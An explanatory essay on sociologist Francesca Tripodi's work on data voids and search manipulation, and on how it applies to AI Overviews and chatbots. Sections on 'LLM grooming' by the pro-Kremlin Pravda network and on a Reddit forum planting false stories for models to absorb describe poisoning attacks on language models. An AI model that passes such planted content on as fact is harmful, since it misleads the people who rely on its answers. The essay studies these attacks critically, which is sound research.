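# Francesca Tripodi on generative AI search, chatbots and information integrity

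## How search is manipulated, in Tripodi's account

Francesca Tripodi is a sociologist who studies how people look things up online and how political groups influence what they find. She is an associate professor in the School of Information and Library Science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and also works on gender inequality on Wikipedia, according to *Francesca Tripodi*, a profile from the university's Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP). Her book *The Propagandists' Playbook*, published by Yale University Press in 2022, is based on interviews and observation inside two Republican groups during Virginia's 2017 race for governor. She testified at two Senate Judiciary Committee hearings on whether technology companies suppress conservative views, *Stifling Free Speech* in April 2019 and *Google and Censorship through Search Engines* that July.

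Nearly all of this work concerns search results presented as a page of links. Since May 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links on many results pages in the United States, and chatbots answer similar questions without a results page. How much of Tripodi's account applies to these tools depends on how much of it relies on links.

### Filling an empty search

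A search engine ranks pages by how likely they are to satisfy someone who typed a particular set of words. This works well for basketball, because many people have written about it. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) looked at searches where it works badly. Michael Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and danah boyd worked at Microsoft Research and the institute Data & Society. They called a search term a "data void" if little relevant material exists for it, or only bad material.

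Their clearest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. A search for the name brought up mostly pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a few pages containing the name and did a little search engine optimization (making pages rank higher) could have reached the first page of results. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led anyone to the second page. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines at the time, which their designers had built to return something, never displayed a notice that there was too little information.

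A void does no harm until somebody searches for it, so a manipulator has to both fill it with content and get people to search for it. Tripodi calls the first task keyword curation, which means creating or promoting a phrase and filling the web with content tagged with it. She calls the second strategic signalling, which means using broadcasts, podcasts, speeches and other media to prompt an audience to search for that phrase.

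Neither idea was wholly new. The fuller 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* already had a category of "strategic new terms", which manipulators coin, surround with content and then push into the news. Tripodi's main addition is the network of people and outlets that promotes these terms. In a 2024 conference talk, published as *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* (Tripodi and Moeller, 2025), she argued that the method depends on an extensive network outside the internet, because web pages alone cannot make people curious about a phrase they have never heard.

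The case of Nellie Ohr, which Tripodi describes in Salon's *How the right is winning the hashtag wars* (2022), shows both halves of this process. Ohr had worked for Fusion GPS, the research firm behind a disputed dossier on Donald Trump, and was married to a Justice Department official. Few people had heard of her. Right-wing sites published a series of articles presenting her as part of a plot to remove Trump from office. The articles linked to one another, and many shared the same copied text. Fox News then took up the allegations. During Trump's first impeachment, Representative Devin Nunes said in his opening remarks that Ohr was the person to pay attention to. Viewers who wondered who she was searched Google and found the articles. Tripodi and Marwick's *CITAP Statement to the Jan 6 Select Committee* (2023), a submission to the congressional inquiry into the attack on the US Capitol,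 reports that the first seven results for Ohr's name all came from conservative media.

It is harder to establish how deliberate this was. Tripodi and a data scientist collected the tags that YouTube channels attach to their own videos and found that Fox News was 6.7 times as likely as MSNBC to use "AOC", the nickname of the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This is decent evidence of the producers' intent but weaker evidence that the tags affected the rankings, because search engines also weigh page text, links and the behaviour of earlier users.

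*Disinformation optimised*, an analysis of 29 "junk news" sites between 2016 and 2019, offers some independent support. The searches on which those sites ranked highest included carefully chosen keyword combinations that filled data voids. They also included the sites' own names, and people who type "breitbart.com" already intend to go there. In a review of *The Propagandists' Playbook*, Lanuza (2023) admires the book but complains that it never makes clear who its "conservative elites" are, or whether they invent the stories or only amplify them. This is a real gap because Tripodi's account rests on coordination.

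### Deep stories and ideological dialects

A curated phrase also has to appeal to the people who hear it. To explain this appeal, Tripodi borrows the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's idea of a deep story, a familiar story that feels true to a group whether or not it is. She adds her own concept, the ideological dialect, which is the wording that people with a given worldview use for a subject and therefore type into a search box.

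Tripodi starts with a simple example, the colour of the sky. A search for why the sky is blue brings up NASA and the US weather and oceans agency, while a search for why the sky is *not* blue brings up a song of that title and articles explaining that the sky is not really blue. Each set of results is relevant to the words typed and tends to confirm the assumption behind them.

Tripodi gave the Senate a political example in July 2019. In autumn 2017, Trump had claimed that football players who knelt during the national anthem were hurting the league's television ratings. People who checked this by searching "NFL ratings down" found headlines that agreed with him, while searching "NFL ratings up" produced headlines that said the opposite. She concluded that "there is no such thing as a neutral Google search".

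She directed this argument at Robert Epstein, who had claimed, based on experiments, that Google's results lean liberal and could sway elections. Epstein chose the search terms in advance, and Tripodi objected that this leaves out the step where people's own slant enters. The objection is fair, but a researcher who wants to measure the engine's own effect has to keep the wording constant, so the two methods suit different questions.

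### "Stop the steal", 2016 to 2021

Tripodi's fullest example, the phrase "stop the steal," combines all these parts. She grants that the phrase is not compelling by itself. Its force, she says, comes from a deep story in which outsiders are stealing elections and the country will be lost unless its rightful owners push back. She traces that story to Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, when Black men voted for the first time and elected Black representatives, and allegations of fraud followed.

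The slogan surfaced on Twitter before the 2016 election. Roger Stone, a Republican consultant and Trump ally, promoted it. Tripodi and Marwick found many of the claims made in 2020 in the 2016 tweets: that the financier George Soros had paid to rig the vote, that "illegal aliens" were voting, and that the voting machines were unreliable. Google Trends, which scales interest in a search term from 0 to 100 relative to all searches, shows small rises in interest in the slogan in 2016 and around the 2018 midterms.

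In 2020 the signalling came from Trump himself. He tweeted in May that mail-in ballots would produce a rigged election, and in November he retweeted a television report on the false theory that Dominion voting machines had switched votes. In her talk, Tripodi says searches for "Stop the Steal" peaked just before the election. Reports from the time suggest the surge on social media came just after it. Hatewatch (2020), the Southern Poverty Law Center's extremism monitor, described a "Stop the Steal" Facebook group that formed the day after the vote and gained over 300,000 members within a day, before Facebook removed it.

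Searches dipped and then rose again shortly before January 6, 2021. Tripodi says that typing "stop the" into Google at that time brought up the suggestion "steal rally", and that the results listed the rally nearest to the searcher. Search engines draw their suggestions from what other people have typed, so once enough listeners search for a phrase from a broadcast, the engine starts suggesting it to people who never heard the broadcast. Those who followed the suggestion could feel that they had done their own research. On January 6, Trump addressed the crowd near the White House, credited his supporters with inventing the slogan, and told them to "fight like hell". Rioters then broke into the Capitol.

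Parts of this account are better supported than others. Search volumes show when people were curious, not who planned it. Molloy (2020), writing for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, saw no direct connection between the later hashtag campaign and Stone's 2016 group of the same name. That is at least as consistent with several people picking up a handy slogan as with four years of patient curation. By November 2020 the phrase was also no longer a data void, since hostile articles such as Molloy's and Hatewatch's were using it too. The autocomplete episode of January 2021 therefore differs slightly from the Ohr case, because the manipulation worked through the number of people searching.

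### Does worldview change the query?

Tripodi compares two searches about voting in Washington State to show how dialects affect results. "Noncitizen voting rights Washington State" brought up the state's Secretary of State and the government of King County. "Illegal alien voter fraud Spokane WA" brought up, most prominently, a newspaper article almost two decades old about illegal immigrants voting. She presents the searches as illustrations with no scientific method behind them, and that caution is needed because the queries differ in more than dialect. The first concerns rights in the state, while the second concerns fraud in Spokane, and naming the city would by itself favour its local paper.

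The proper test is Tripodi's study with Aashka Dave, *Abortion Near Me?* (Bolla Tripodi and Dave, 2023). According to Tripodi and Moeller, the researchers met 52 people at five libraries in different parts of North Carolina. (The figures in the published article's abstract are 42 people and four counties.) Everyone used a borrowed university laptop that was not linked to any user profile, so that personal history would not affect the results. The researchers described a good friend who is unexpectedly pregnant and considering ending the pregnancy, asked each participant for a position, and then asked for a search that fitted it. Participants chose their own search terms, a feature Tripodi had found missing from Epstein's experiments.

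A little over half of the participants said they would support the friend's decision. Their searches were almost identical: "Planned Parenthood" (the largest American provider of abortions), "abortion near me", or "abortion" plus the name of the state. Participants who would not support it searched for a much wider range of things, including adoption and counselling, and generally avoided Planned Parenthood. Participants' positions therefore shaped the wording of their searches, at least among these few dozen people in one state.

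Google's results fit the theory less neatly. "Planned Parenthood near me" returned the nearest clinic. For "abortion near me" and "abortion" with the state's name, many of the top maps and links were for crisis pregnancy centers, which do not provide abortions and exist to dissuade people from having them. CITAP's *Hey Google*, a newsletter summary of the study, notes that "alternatives for abortion" also returned such centers, so people with opposite aims could get similar results despite using different words.

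Bolla Tripodi and Dave attribute this to search optimization and advertising. The centers buy ads tied to the word "abortion" and make their websites look like those of health clinics. Geography probably plays a part too. Mejova, Gracyk and Robertson (2022), who independently audited Google's abortion results, cite a figure that 90% of US counties had no abortion clinic in 2014, and a "near me" search can rank only nearby places. They also found that the results improved after Google updated its algorithm. Wording is therefore one influence among several, and a supporter of abortion rights who typed the most obvious words could still be misdirected.

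### From a list of links to a written answer

Generative search adds steps between the words a person types and the answer they read. Suppose someone asks whether noncitizens can vote in Washington State. A language model first turns the question into one or more search queries, which may contain words the person never used. A search index returns pages for those queries, and the system selects passages from them. The model then receives the passages and the original question and writes an answer. Finally, the system adds citations, usually as links beside a sentence or in a side panel.

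A chatbot can also answer without searching, using only patterns the model learned from training on a huge body of text from before a cut-off date. Because it has retrieved no pages, its answer has no sources in the ordinary sense, even if it includes something that looks like a reference.

A conventional search engine matches the searcher's phrase more or less directly against its index, and the searcher picks from the list of links. A generative search system picks the results itself, and it may keep the searcher's dialect or translate it into blander wording before it looks anything up.

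Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, measured how quickly this arrangement has spread. They ran the same set of nearly 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, eventually covering 243 countries. Because the wording never changed, any increase had to come from Google rather than users. AI Overviews appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 a year later. France, Turkey and China were among the countries still without them. In the United States, the share of queries that returned an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. The queries were all in English and came from research collections and lists of popular searches, so the 67% figure does not measure how often Americans' actual searches return one.

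Across all the countries in 2025, Google showed an AI answer for 60% of queries phrased as questions, 37% of those phrased as statements and 12% of searches for a particular website. It included references with half of the AI answers about Covid and 92% of those on other topics.

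## Data voids in AI-generated answers

Tripodi argues that the harm from a data void comes from what fills it. Tripodi and Moeller report that, in the discussion after her 2024 talk, she said there will always be some voids and that the issue is "the garbage they are filled with". She made the same point in May 2024 on a panel at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). According to CSMaP's *Event Recap* (2024), she added that voids are worse in AI search because a conversational answer seems more trustworthy.

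Tripodi also argues that gaps in Wikipedia carry over into systems built on it. In a 2021 radio interview, Connecticut Public's *Who Gets To Be Notable And Who Doesn't*, she said that Wikipedia "teaches AI systems", so when women go missing from it, they also go missing from almost every other way of looking things up. By 2024 she was citing ChatGPT as an example, saying that if you ask it for notable scientists or artists, a disproportionate number will be men.

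These claims are slightly in tension because they describe different kinds of harm. When a search for Nellie Ohr returns seven articles from partisan outlets, bad information has replaced good information. A list of scientists that leaves out a woman who belonged on it does harm through the omission, even though nothing on the list is false.

### Who gets a Wikipedia biography

Tripodi (2021), in *Ms. Categorized*, studied how Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide who deserves a page. She interviewed 33 people and observed 15 "edit-a-thons", day-long events in 2016 and 2017 where people met to add pages about women. Editors told her that other users kept nominating their new pages for deletion, sometimes before the event was over. Wikipedia requires a subject to be "notable", which means that reliable, independent sources have covered it in some depth. Anyone who doubts a subject's notability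 can nominate the page for deletion, and editors then argue over whether to keep, delete or merge it.

To see whether this happened to women more often, Tripodi and a computer scientist collected the records of 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. Women were the subjects of 17 to 18% of all biographies on English-language Wikipedia in those years, but of more than 25% of the nominated ones. Their share of nominations reached 41% in April 2017. Tripodi counted a nomination as mistaken if editors decided to keep the page, since that decision meant the page had met the standard all along. Roughly 25% of the nominations of women's biographies were mistaken by this measure, compared with 17% of the men's.

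The second comparison may be skewed because Women in Red, a group that writes women's biographies, runs a bot that alerts its members when someone nominates one of their pages for deletion. Women's pages may therefore have had better defenders, which would raise the share that survived even if the pages were no stronger. Editors may also have nominated women's pages more often partly because many of them were new. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) partly addresses this concern about newness by tracking biographies through their whole editorial life, and it too found that editors nominate women's pages sooner than men's.

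Tripodi's best-known case is Donna Strickland, a laser physicist. Someone created a Wikipedia page about her on March 7, 2014. Another editor flagged it for "speedy deletion" within six minutes, and it soon disappeared. Strickland had no page when she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2018. Tripodi reads this as a judgment that Strickland was not notable enough. After the press picked up the story, men's and women's pages were mistakenly nominated for deletion at equal rates in October and November 2018, and then the gap returned.

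How much of this reaches a language model is less clear than Tripodi's remarks suggest. Editors kept the pages she counted as mistakes, so those pages leave no gap in training data. Gaps come from pages that editors deleted or nobody wrote. Tripodi did not assess whether the deleted pages deserved to stay, and she calls for research on that question. She also cites an earlier analysis of about 6,300 deletion discussions, which found that women academics were no more likely than men to lose their pages. *Ms. Categorized* is therefore better evidence of extra work for editors than of missing knowledge in AI.

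### Do language models inherit the gap?

Tripodi's remark about ChatGPT came without a model version, an exact prompt or a count. Other researchers have since tested the idea more carefully.

In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to profile 100,000 physicists by name, then checked the answers. Among physicists with similar citation records and career stages, the models were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to recognise those who had a Wikipedia page. The team also found 53 physicists whose pages had appeared between the training cut-offs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. Having a page raised their chance of recognition by about 27 points relative to similar colleagues. This is good evidence that Wikipedia shapes what models learn, although 53 people is a small group, and a physicist who gets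 a page may be attracting other coverage at the same time.

The results on gender are less kind to Tripodi's explanation. Once Liu and colleagues had adjusted for citations and career stage, Wikipedia showed no significant difference between male and female physicists, while all three models still recognised men more often. At least part of the models' gap must then come from somewhere else. (The adjustment also hides any disadvantage that women face in getting cited in the first place.)

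Asking for a list of names is closer to what Tripodi tried. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, found that lists of physicists from openly available models reproduced the field's male majority. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) compared authors whose papers three models recommended with the real population of authors, and found an almost identical mix of men and women. A mostly male list can therefore accurately reflect a mostly male field. Whether that is acceptable depends on the list's purpose, but objecting to it is different from saying that the model distorts the field.

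Researchers have also tested newer models, though not the newest. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, audited 22 models on the same kind of task in physics. Letting Google's Gemini models search the web made their lists more accurate but less diverse and less representative of the field, so live search alone does not repair the gap. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, extended the test to six disciplines and 43 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger and proprietary models got more facts right, with no comparable improvement in how well their lists represented each field's scholars.

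*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a significant gap in favour of men among computer science faculty, but no clear gap in two smaller groups of researchers. Its method for inferring gender from first names excludes most Chinese and Korean names, so the gap may partly reflect where names come from. The pattern Tripodi noticed has persisted beyond ChatGPT's 2024 models, but its size varies with the field and the measure used. These audits cover academics, so they don't test her anecdotal remark about artists.

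### Eating rocks

In May 2024, people shared screenshots of an AI Overview that answered a joke question about how many rocks to eat. As Tripodi recalled it, the answer was that geologists recommend eating one small rock a day. She called this "a silly but great example of a data void".

Google used the same term. Its blog post *AI Overviews*, of 30 May 2024, said that practically no one had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and that little on the web seriously considered it. One page that did address it was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The Overview drew on that page and linked to it. Google denied that the model had made anything up, saying that it builds Overviews to show only information that top web results support.

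Four different faults can lie behind a wrong answer like this:

- No good source exists.
- A good source exists, but the system ranks it too low to use it.
- The system takes satire literally.
- The model invents the claim.

Google attributed the answer to a missing source and misread satire. Poor ranking probably contributed too. Medical writing about people who swallow stones and soil is plentiful, but the web lacked a serious page that answered the question in the words people typed. The void was mainly one of phrasing, which fits Tripodi's wider argument that search favours pages that share the searcher's premise. The model had very likely seen enough ordinary text in training to work out that rocks are not food, but Google had designed the feature to stick to what it retrieved. That design helps prevent fabricated answers, but in this case it led the feature to base its answer on satire.

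The example also fits poorly with the claim that the harm lies in what fills a void. The satire was not garbage, and nobody had planted it to deceive. It did no harm until a system removed the signs that it was a joke and presented it as advice. Most readers would have recognised it as satire on a page of links. Google's fixes are consistent with this reading. Google says it made more than a dozen changes, which included improving its detection of nonsensical questions, which should get no Overview, and limiting the use of humour as a source.

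### Dead of rabies

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-generated result claiming that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance, who had also died. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) traces part of this claim to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members write false stories in the hope that AI models will absorb them. Vance's death from rabies was one of their favourites. Dellinger blames the rest on the AI, which combined several sources badly and invented connections between them.

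Trump and Vance are widely covered, but news organisations do not publish articles ruling out events that no one has reported, such as the vice president having rabies. Anyone who invents a strange enough event therefore creates both a small data void and the material to fill it. Golebiewski and boyd's "strategic new terms" work in much the same way. But the Reddit users were writing for machines, so they did not need a television host or a member of Congress to make the public curious, a step Tripodi considered essential in conventional search.

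The models may also have mattered. Most of those Dellinger lists as behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools are small, such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku. A stronger model might have inferred that two such deaths would have been widely reported.

### Russian propaganda: planted or just found?

It is disputed whether propagandists do this systematically. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argues in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that they do. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. Sadeghi uses the term "LLM grooming" for deliberately flooding the web with falsehoods so that language models pick them up, either in training or when they search.

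Sadeghi's clearest example is Jepp Hansen, supposedly a Danish F-16 instructor who died in a Russian strike on Ukraine in January 2025. Denmark's military says that no such instructor exists. Before the story, the only Jepp Hansen online was an obscure 19th-century Danish immigrant to America, so almost nothing competed with the Russian version, and several chatbots repeated it. Sadeghi also quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, who told a Moscow roundtable that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This is decent evidence of intent to influence the models, though propagandists have reason to exaggerate their influence.

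Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagree. On April 22, 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned false claims that the press had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot from both Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 of these (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), mostly alongside a warning or debunking, and just four answers used them to support a falsehood.

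The gap between a third and 5% could exist without either side miscounting, because NewsGuard used different chatbots and prompts. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding scheme, and that it grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also sells a product meant to protect AI models from such claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But the smaller study used only English, so it would miss the languages where data voids are probably worst. Sadeghi reports that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and that other testers found them especially prone to citing Pravda in languages with little reliable material, such as Gaelic and Finnish.

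The two sides disagree less about the mechanism than it seems, since both find falsehoods where there is little credible coverage. Sadeghi grants that chatbots handle well-covered events reliably. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. In the other study, all 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to the narrow prompts, and none in answers to prompts about widely debunked claims.

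Alyukov and colleagues take this pattern as evidence against grooming, which they would expect to affect all kinds of prompts. This is a weak test, because a propagandist following the method in Tripodi's book would target obscure topics and produce the same pattern. The researchers admit they cannot rule this out. Their better argument is that the Pravda network translates and republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not the Western press has covered the subject, which does not look like careful targeting. That may well be right about Pravda, but on Tripodi's account grooming and data voids are not competing explanations, because deliberately filling a void is the manipulation.

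A data void also cannot be the whole explanation for the links to Pravda. All four chatbots received identical prompts and had the same shortage of good sources, but nearly all the links came from Copilot.

### AI-written pages as filler

Text written by a language model can also fill a data void. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, cite Tripodi's talk among several sources for the worry that AI search will rely on AI-written pages where authoritative ones are missing. Tripodi complained in the talk about low-quality content in general and did not single out AI-written pages, so this more specific worry is better credited to others.

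Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment. They collected 26,266 cited pages, extracted text from 19,154, and ran it through Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-generated writing. Pangram classified about 16% of those pages as AI-generated. The true share may well be higher, because in an earlier trial Pangram misclassified none of 200 human-written texts but missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-run.

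Text written by AI is not necessarily false. Some of the flagged pages were on US government sites, and the researchers did not check whether any of the pages were accurate. They also did not select questions with few good sources, so the 16% does not measure how often AI text fills data voids. However, the 25 most-cited sites supplied only about 3% of the flagged pages, and the rest came from many sites that the engines cited far less often. This suggests a possible link to data voids, because pages that fill them would also tend to be on less-cited sites.

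Pangram flagged 27.8% of the pages that Copilot cited, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. All four engines answered the same questions and could draw on the same web, so their figures should have been much closer if a lack of human-written pages were the main cause. A good part of what looks like a data void may therefore be poor selection among existing sources.

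## What users ask and what sources they can see

Tripodi's work on ideological dialects, including her abortion study with Dave, is about conventional search engines. In an interview with Bob Sullivan for his podcast *The problem with ‘Do your own research’* (2022), she said that people think of Google as a window or a helpful librarian when it is often a mirror. A language model might reflect searchers' views back to them less, because it can recognise that two loaded phrases refer to the same subject and give both searchers the same facts.

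### Fifteen-minute cities and chemtrails

An Australian test from January 2026 suggests that wording still matters, though less on some subjects than on others. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam chose an older conspiracy theory and a newer one. The older theory, "chemtrails", dates from the 1990s and holds that the trails behind aircraft are part of a large programme to modify the weather or climate. The newer theory holds that the "15-minute city", a planning model in which residents can reach everyday services quickly, is a global elite's plan to monitor and control them.

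For each subject, the researchers wrote some neutral queries and some that reflected the conspiracy theory, using online forums and Google Trends as guides. For a week, they collected the first page of Google's results. The conspiratorial queries produced noticeably different AI Overviews, especially when they used a lesser-known version of the theory or a word that hinted at belief, such as "15 minute city segregation" instead of "15-minute cities".

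On both subjects, the Overviews generally debunked the theory when the query was conspiratorial, though often just by calling it misinformation without explaining why. On chemtrails, they rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory. The worst results were for 15-minute cities, where 12.5% of the Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

That percentage depends on a judgment that is harder to make for 15-minute cities than for chemtrails, because people can object to a traffic scheme without believing in a conspiracy. In one of the researchers' examples, the Overview included the claim that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Some readers would consider that a fair summary of critics' views.

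The reason chemtrails fared better is also unclear. Google demoted conspiratorial results about them after researchers criticised it in 2015, and Kasianenko and colleagues take this as a sign that Google could protect newer subjects too. But the system can also retrieve decades of rebuttals to an old theory, so the difference could come from a partial data void around the newer one. The ordinary links were not clearly safer, since conspiratorial searches also brought up YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. A Google spokesperson more or less conceded the point about wording, telling the researchers that Overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query".

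Some of the variation between answers is unrelated to worldview. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025. When they repeated a query exactly or edited it slightly without changing its meaning, the sources behind AI Overviews changed more than the ordinary search results did. Wording also affected whether Google showed an Overview at all. One appeared for 86% of factual queries phrased as questions and 77% of the same queries phrased as keywords.

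### When the machine writes the search

Chatbots complicate Tripodi's account further because they write their own searches. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of prompts were longer than 20 words, while almost all of the chatbots' searches were shorter than 15. The median number of searches per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. In later rounds, the chatbots made their searches more specific by adding dates, places and names.

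The user's vocabulary still affects what a chatbot searches for. The researchers traced about 30% of the terms in a chatbot's first searches to the user's latest message and about 80% to the conversation's history (the two categories overlap). Dialect in a much earlier message may therefore affect a search, whereas a conventional search box would never have received that message.

As the chatbots kept searching, more of their search terms came from pages they had already retrieved. This could help a propagandist, because if an early result contains a planted phrase, the chatbot may search for that phrase next without a broadcast to prompt it. Amani and colleagues did not test this possibility.

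In late 2026, Qui News Pisa's *Studio Unipi spiega come la Ai interroga i motori di ricerca* (2026) reported that an AI system may query a search engine up to 186 times to answer one question. The number comes from *How AI agents search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), a study led by University of Pisa researchers that recorded about a million runs of five open-source agents. In these systems, a model decides when to search and what to search for.

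The 186 searches were an extreme case. The small model that made them averaged less than one search per question, and no agent averaged more than about ten. People typically make two or three searches in a session. The news report also said that agents write longer queries than people do, but in the study's figures, the agents' queries were about as long as the questions they received, or shorter.

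When the agents searched again, they mostly rewrote the query heavily instead of adding or removing a word or two. They also often repeated earlier queries. Longer and more repetitive searching was weakly associated with wrong answers.

An agent's searches can either weaken or help keyword curation. An agent that rewrites a promoted phrase may end up on pages the promoter does not control. Extra searches give the agent more chances to find a rebuttal, but also a planted page. Names and newly coined terms probably survive rewriting best because they have no synonyms; a search for information about Nellie Ohr, for example, has to include her name.

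The Pisa study cannot show which effect is stronger. Its agents answered benchmark questions from fixed document collections that no one had seeded with propaganda for the study. The study also excluded commercial systems because their intermediate steps are hidden.

Rewriting can also fail people whose wording isn't political. Viviane Ito, one of Tripodi's doctoral students, studies the health information that AI Overviews and ChatGPT give. In earlier work with endometriosis patients, who often wait seven to ten years for a correct diagnosis, she noticed that they describe their pain with metaphors that recur across cultures. "Patients have their own language for what they are experiencing," she says in UNC's *Can AI be a trustworthy health resource?*, adding that AI systems are not always equipped to understand it.

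If she is right, a chatbot could turn a patient's description into a well-worded search for the wrong condition. It could also supply the medical term that the patient lacks, which a conventional search engine is less able to do. For her dissertation, Ito plans to study how this works in practice by watching patients and caregivers use AI health information through a neutral interface and then interviewing them in depth. Her claim about AI systems is so far an informed observation, not a measured result.

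### "Do your own research"

In *‘Do your own research’*, Tripodi, Garcia and Marwick (2023) also offer an explanation for why people believe what a search turns up. They describe "affordance activation", in which propagandists invite people to test a claim using a tool whose quirks those people do not know. An affordance is something a technology allows people to do.

In January 2021, the day after Twitter banned Trump, a co-founder of the conservative site The Federalist tweeted that Twitter would not let anyone hashtag #1984, the title of George Orwell's novel about a surveillance state. His followers tried the hashtag and it did not work, but only because Twitter does not accept hashtags made only of digits. Someone who pointed this out received about 1,000 likes, while the original tweet received 20,000.

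The previous summer, followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about satanic child abusers in the elite, claimed that the furniture company Wayfair was selling trafficked children under the names of overpriced cabinets. They told sceptics to search for Wayfair's product numbers with "SRC USA" on the Russian search engine Yandex. The searches returned disturbing pictures of children. Almost any characters followed by "SRC" would have returned such pictures, because these searches led to a Russian image site that most other search engines block.

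In a third case, articles from a white supremacist magazine appear in Google Scholar among genuine research. The author of one article approves of "pigmentocracies", meaning societies stratified by skin colour. Scholars who wanted a reference for the term cited the article in anti-racist papers, apparently without reading it closely.

People who ran the Twitter and Yandex tests saw real results, but those results did not support their conclusion. Tripodi compares their confidence to the IKEA effect, a finding from business research that people value a product more when they assemble it themselves. In the Sullivan interview, she says that such searching is a scavenger hunt, because someone else has laid out the path. But at the CSMaP event, she said that people can also put "doing your own research" to good use.

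The three cases are good evidence that people take part in spreading false claims, but weaker evidence for the IKEA effect. Tripodi and colleagues did not measure anyone's belief before and after a search, or compare people who found a claim themselves with people who just read it. The original research on the IKEA effect was about consumer products, so applying it to misinformation is still an analogy.

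### Trusting an answer you did not put together

In May 2024, Tripodi warned that conversational answers make data voids more dangerous. That warning assumes people trust answers they are given. If they instead believe what they have assembled themselves, a ready-made answer should convince them less. Tripodi found that right-wing media portray liberals as sheep spoon-fed lies by the mainstream press. An audience that takes pride in checking things for itself might see a paragraph from Google as more spoon-feeding.

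Chatbot users still choose the question, ask follow-ups and can press for a different reply, which may feel like research. An AI Overview appears without anyone asking for it and takes much less effort. The IKEA effect may therefore survive in long chatbot conversations but weaken with Overviews, where trust in the machine or in Google would have to replace it. This is an inference from Tripodi's work, not a claim she has made. A proper test would give people the same false statement both as something to piece together from links and as a finished answer.

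Some evidence suggests that people trust finished answers more. Aubin Le Quéré (2026) reports an experiment in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews for Local Information Seeking*, a talk about searches covering more than 3,000 US counties. Online workers rated AI Overviews as significantly more credible and of higher quality than traditional results, regardless of the mix of sources behind them.

Her audit suggests why this matters for data voids. Google generated Overviews at very high rates even for places with little local information. For poorly covered counties, the Overviews drew disproportionately on databases and aggregators instead of local news or government pages. These databases and aggregators resemble the automatically generated pages that filled the results for Harrold-Oklaunion in 2018, but an Overview rewrites them in fluent prose, which hides the signs that they contain little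 information.

This supports the first half of Tripodi's claim, that AI answers seem more trustworthy. It does not show that conversational style is the reason, because an Overview also differs from a list of links in its length, its position on the page and how much work it saves the reader. Higher credibility is also a problem only when the answer is worse than the reader thinks.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to research products with either a conventional search engine or an AI search tool. The AI group finished faster, wrote fewer but more complex queries, and enjoyed the experience more. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Today's models are much stronger and probably make fewer mistakes, but that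 doesn't mean people have become better at noticing the ones that remain.

The second half of Tripodi's claim, that data voids are more dangerous in AI search, has less support. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the political scientist Kylan Rutherford describes an experiment on belief in misinformation that he ran with colleagues at CSMaP. An earlier study from the same group had found that searching Google about a false story could increase belief in it when few reliable pages existed. The new experiment compared Google's traditional search with Perplexity, an AI search engine that retrieves current web pages. Perplexity also increased belief in false stories when there was a data void, but much less than Google did, and hardly at all among people who used it effectively.

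That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who use a tool well may also be better at spotting false stories. Many participants who used Perplexity also checked its answers on Google, which makes it harder to credit Perplexity alone. Still, the main comparison contradicts Tripodi's prediction. People can find an answer more persuasive and still end up better informed if the system evaluates the sources better than they would have.

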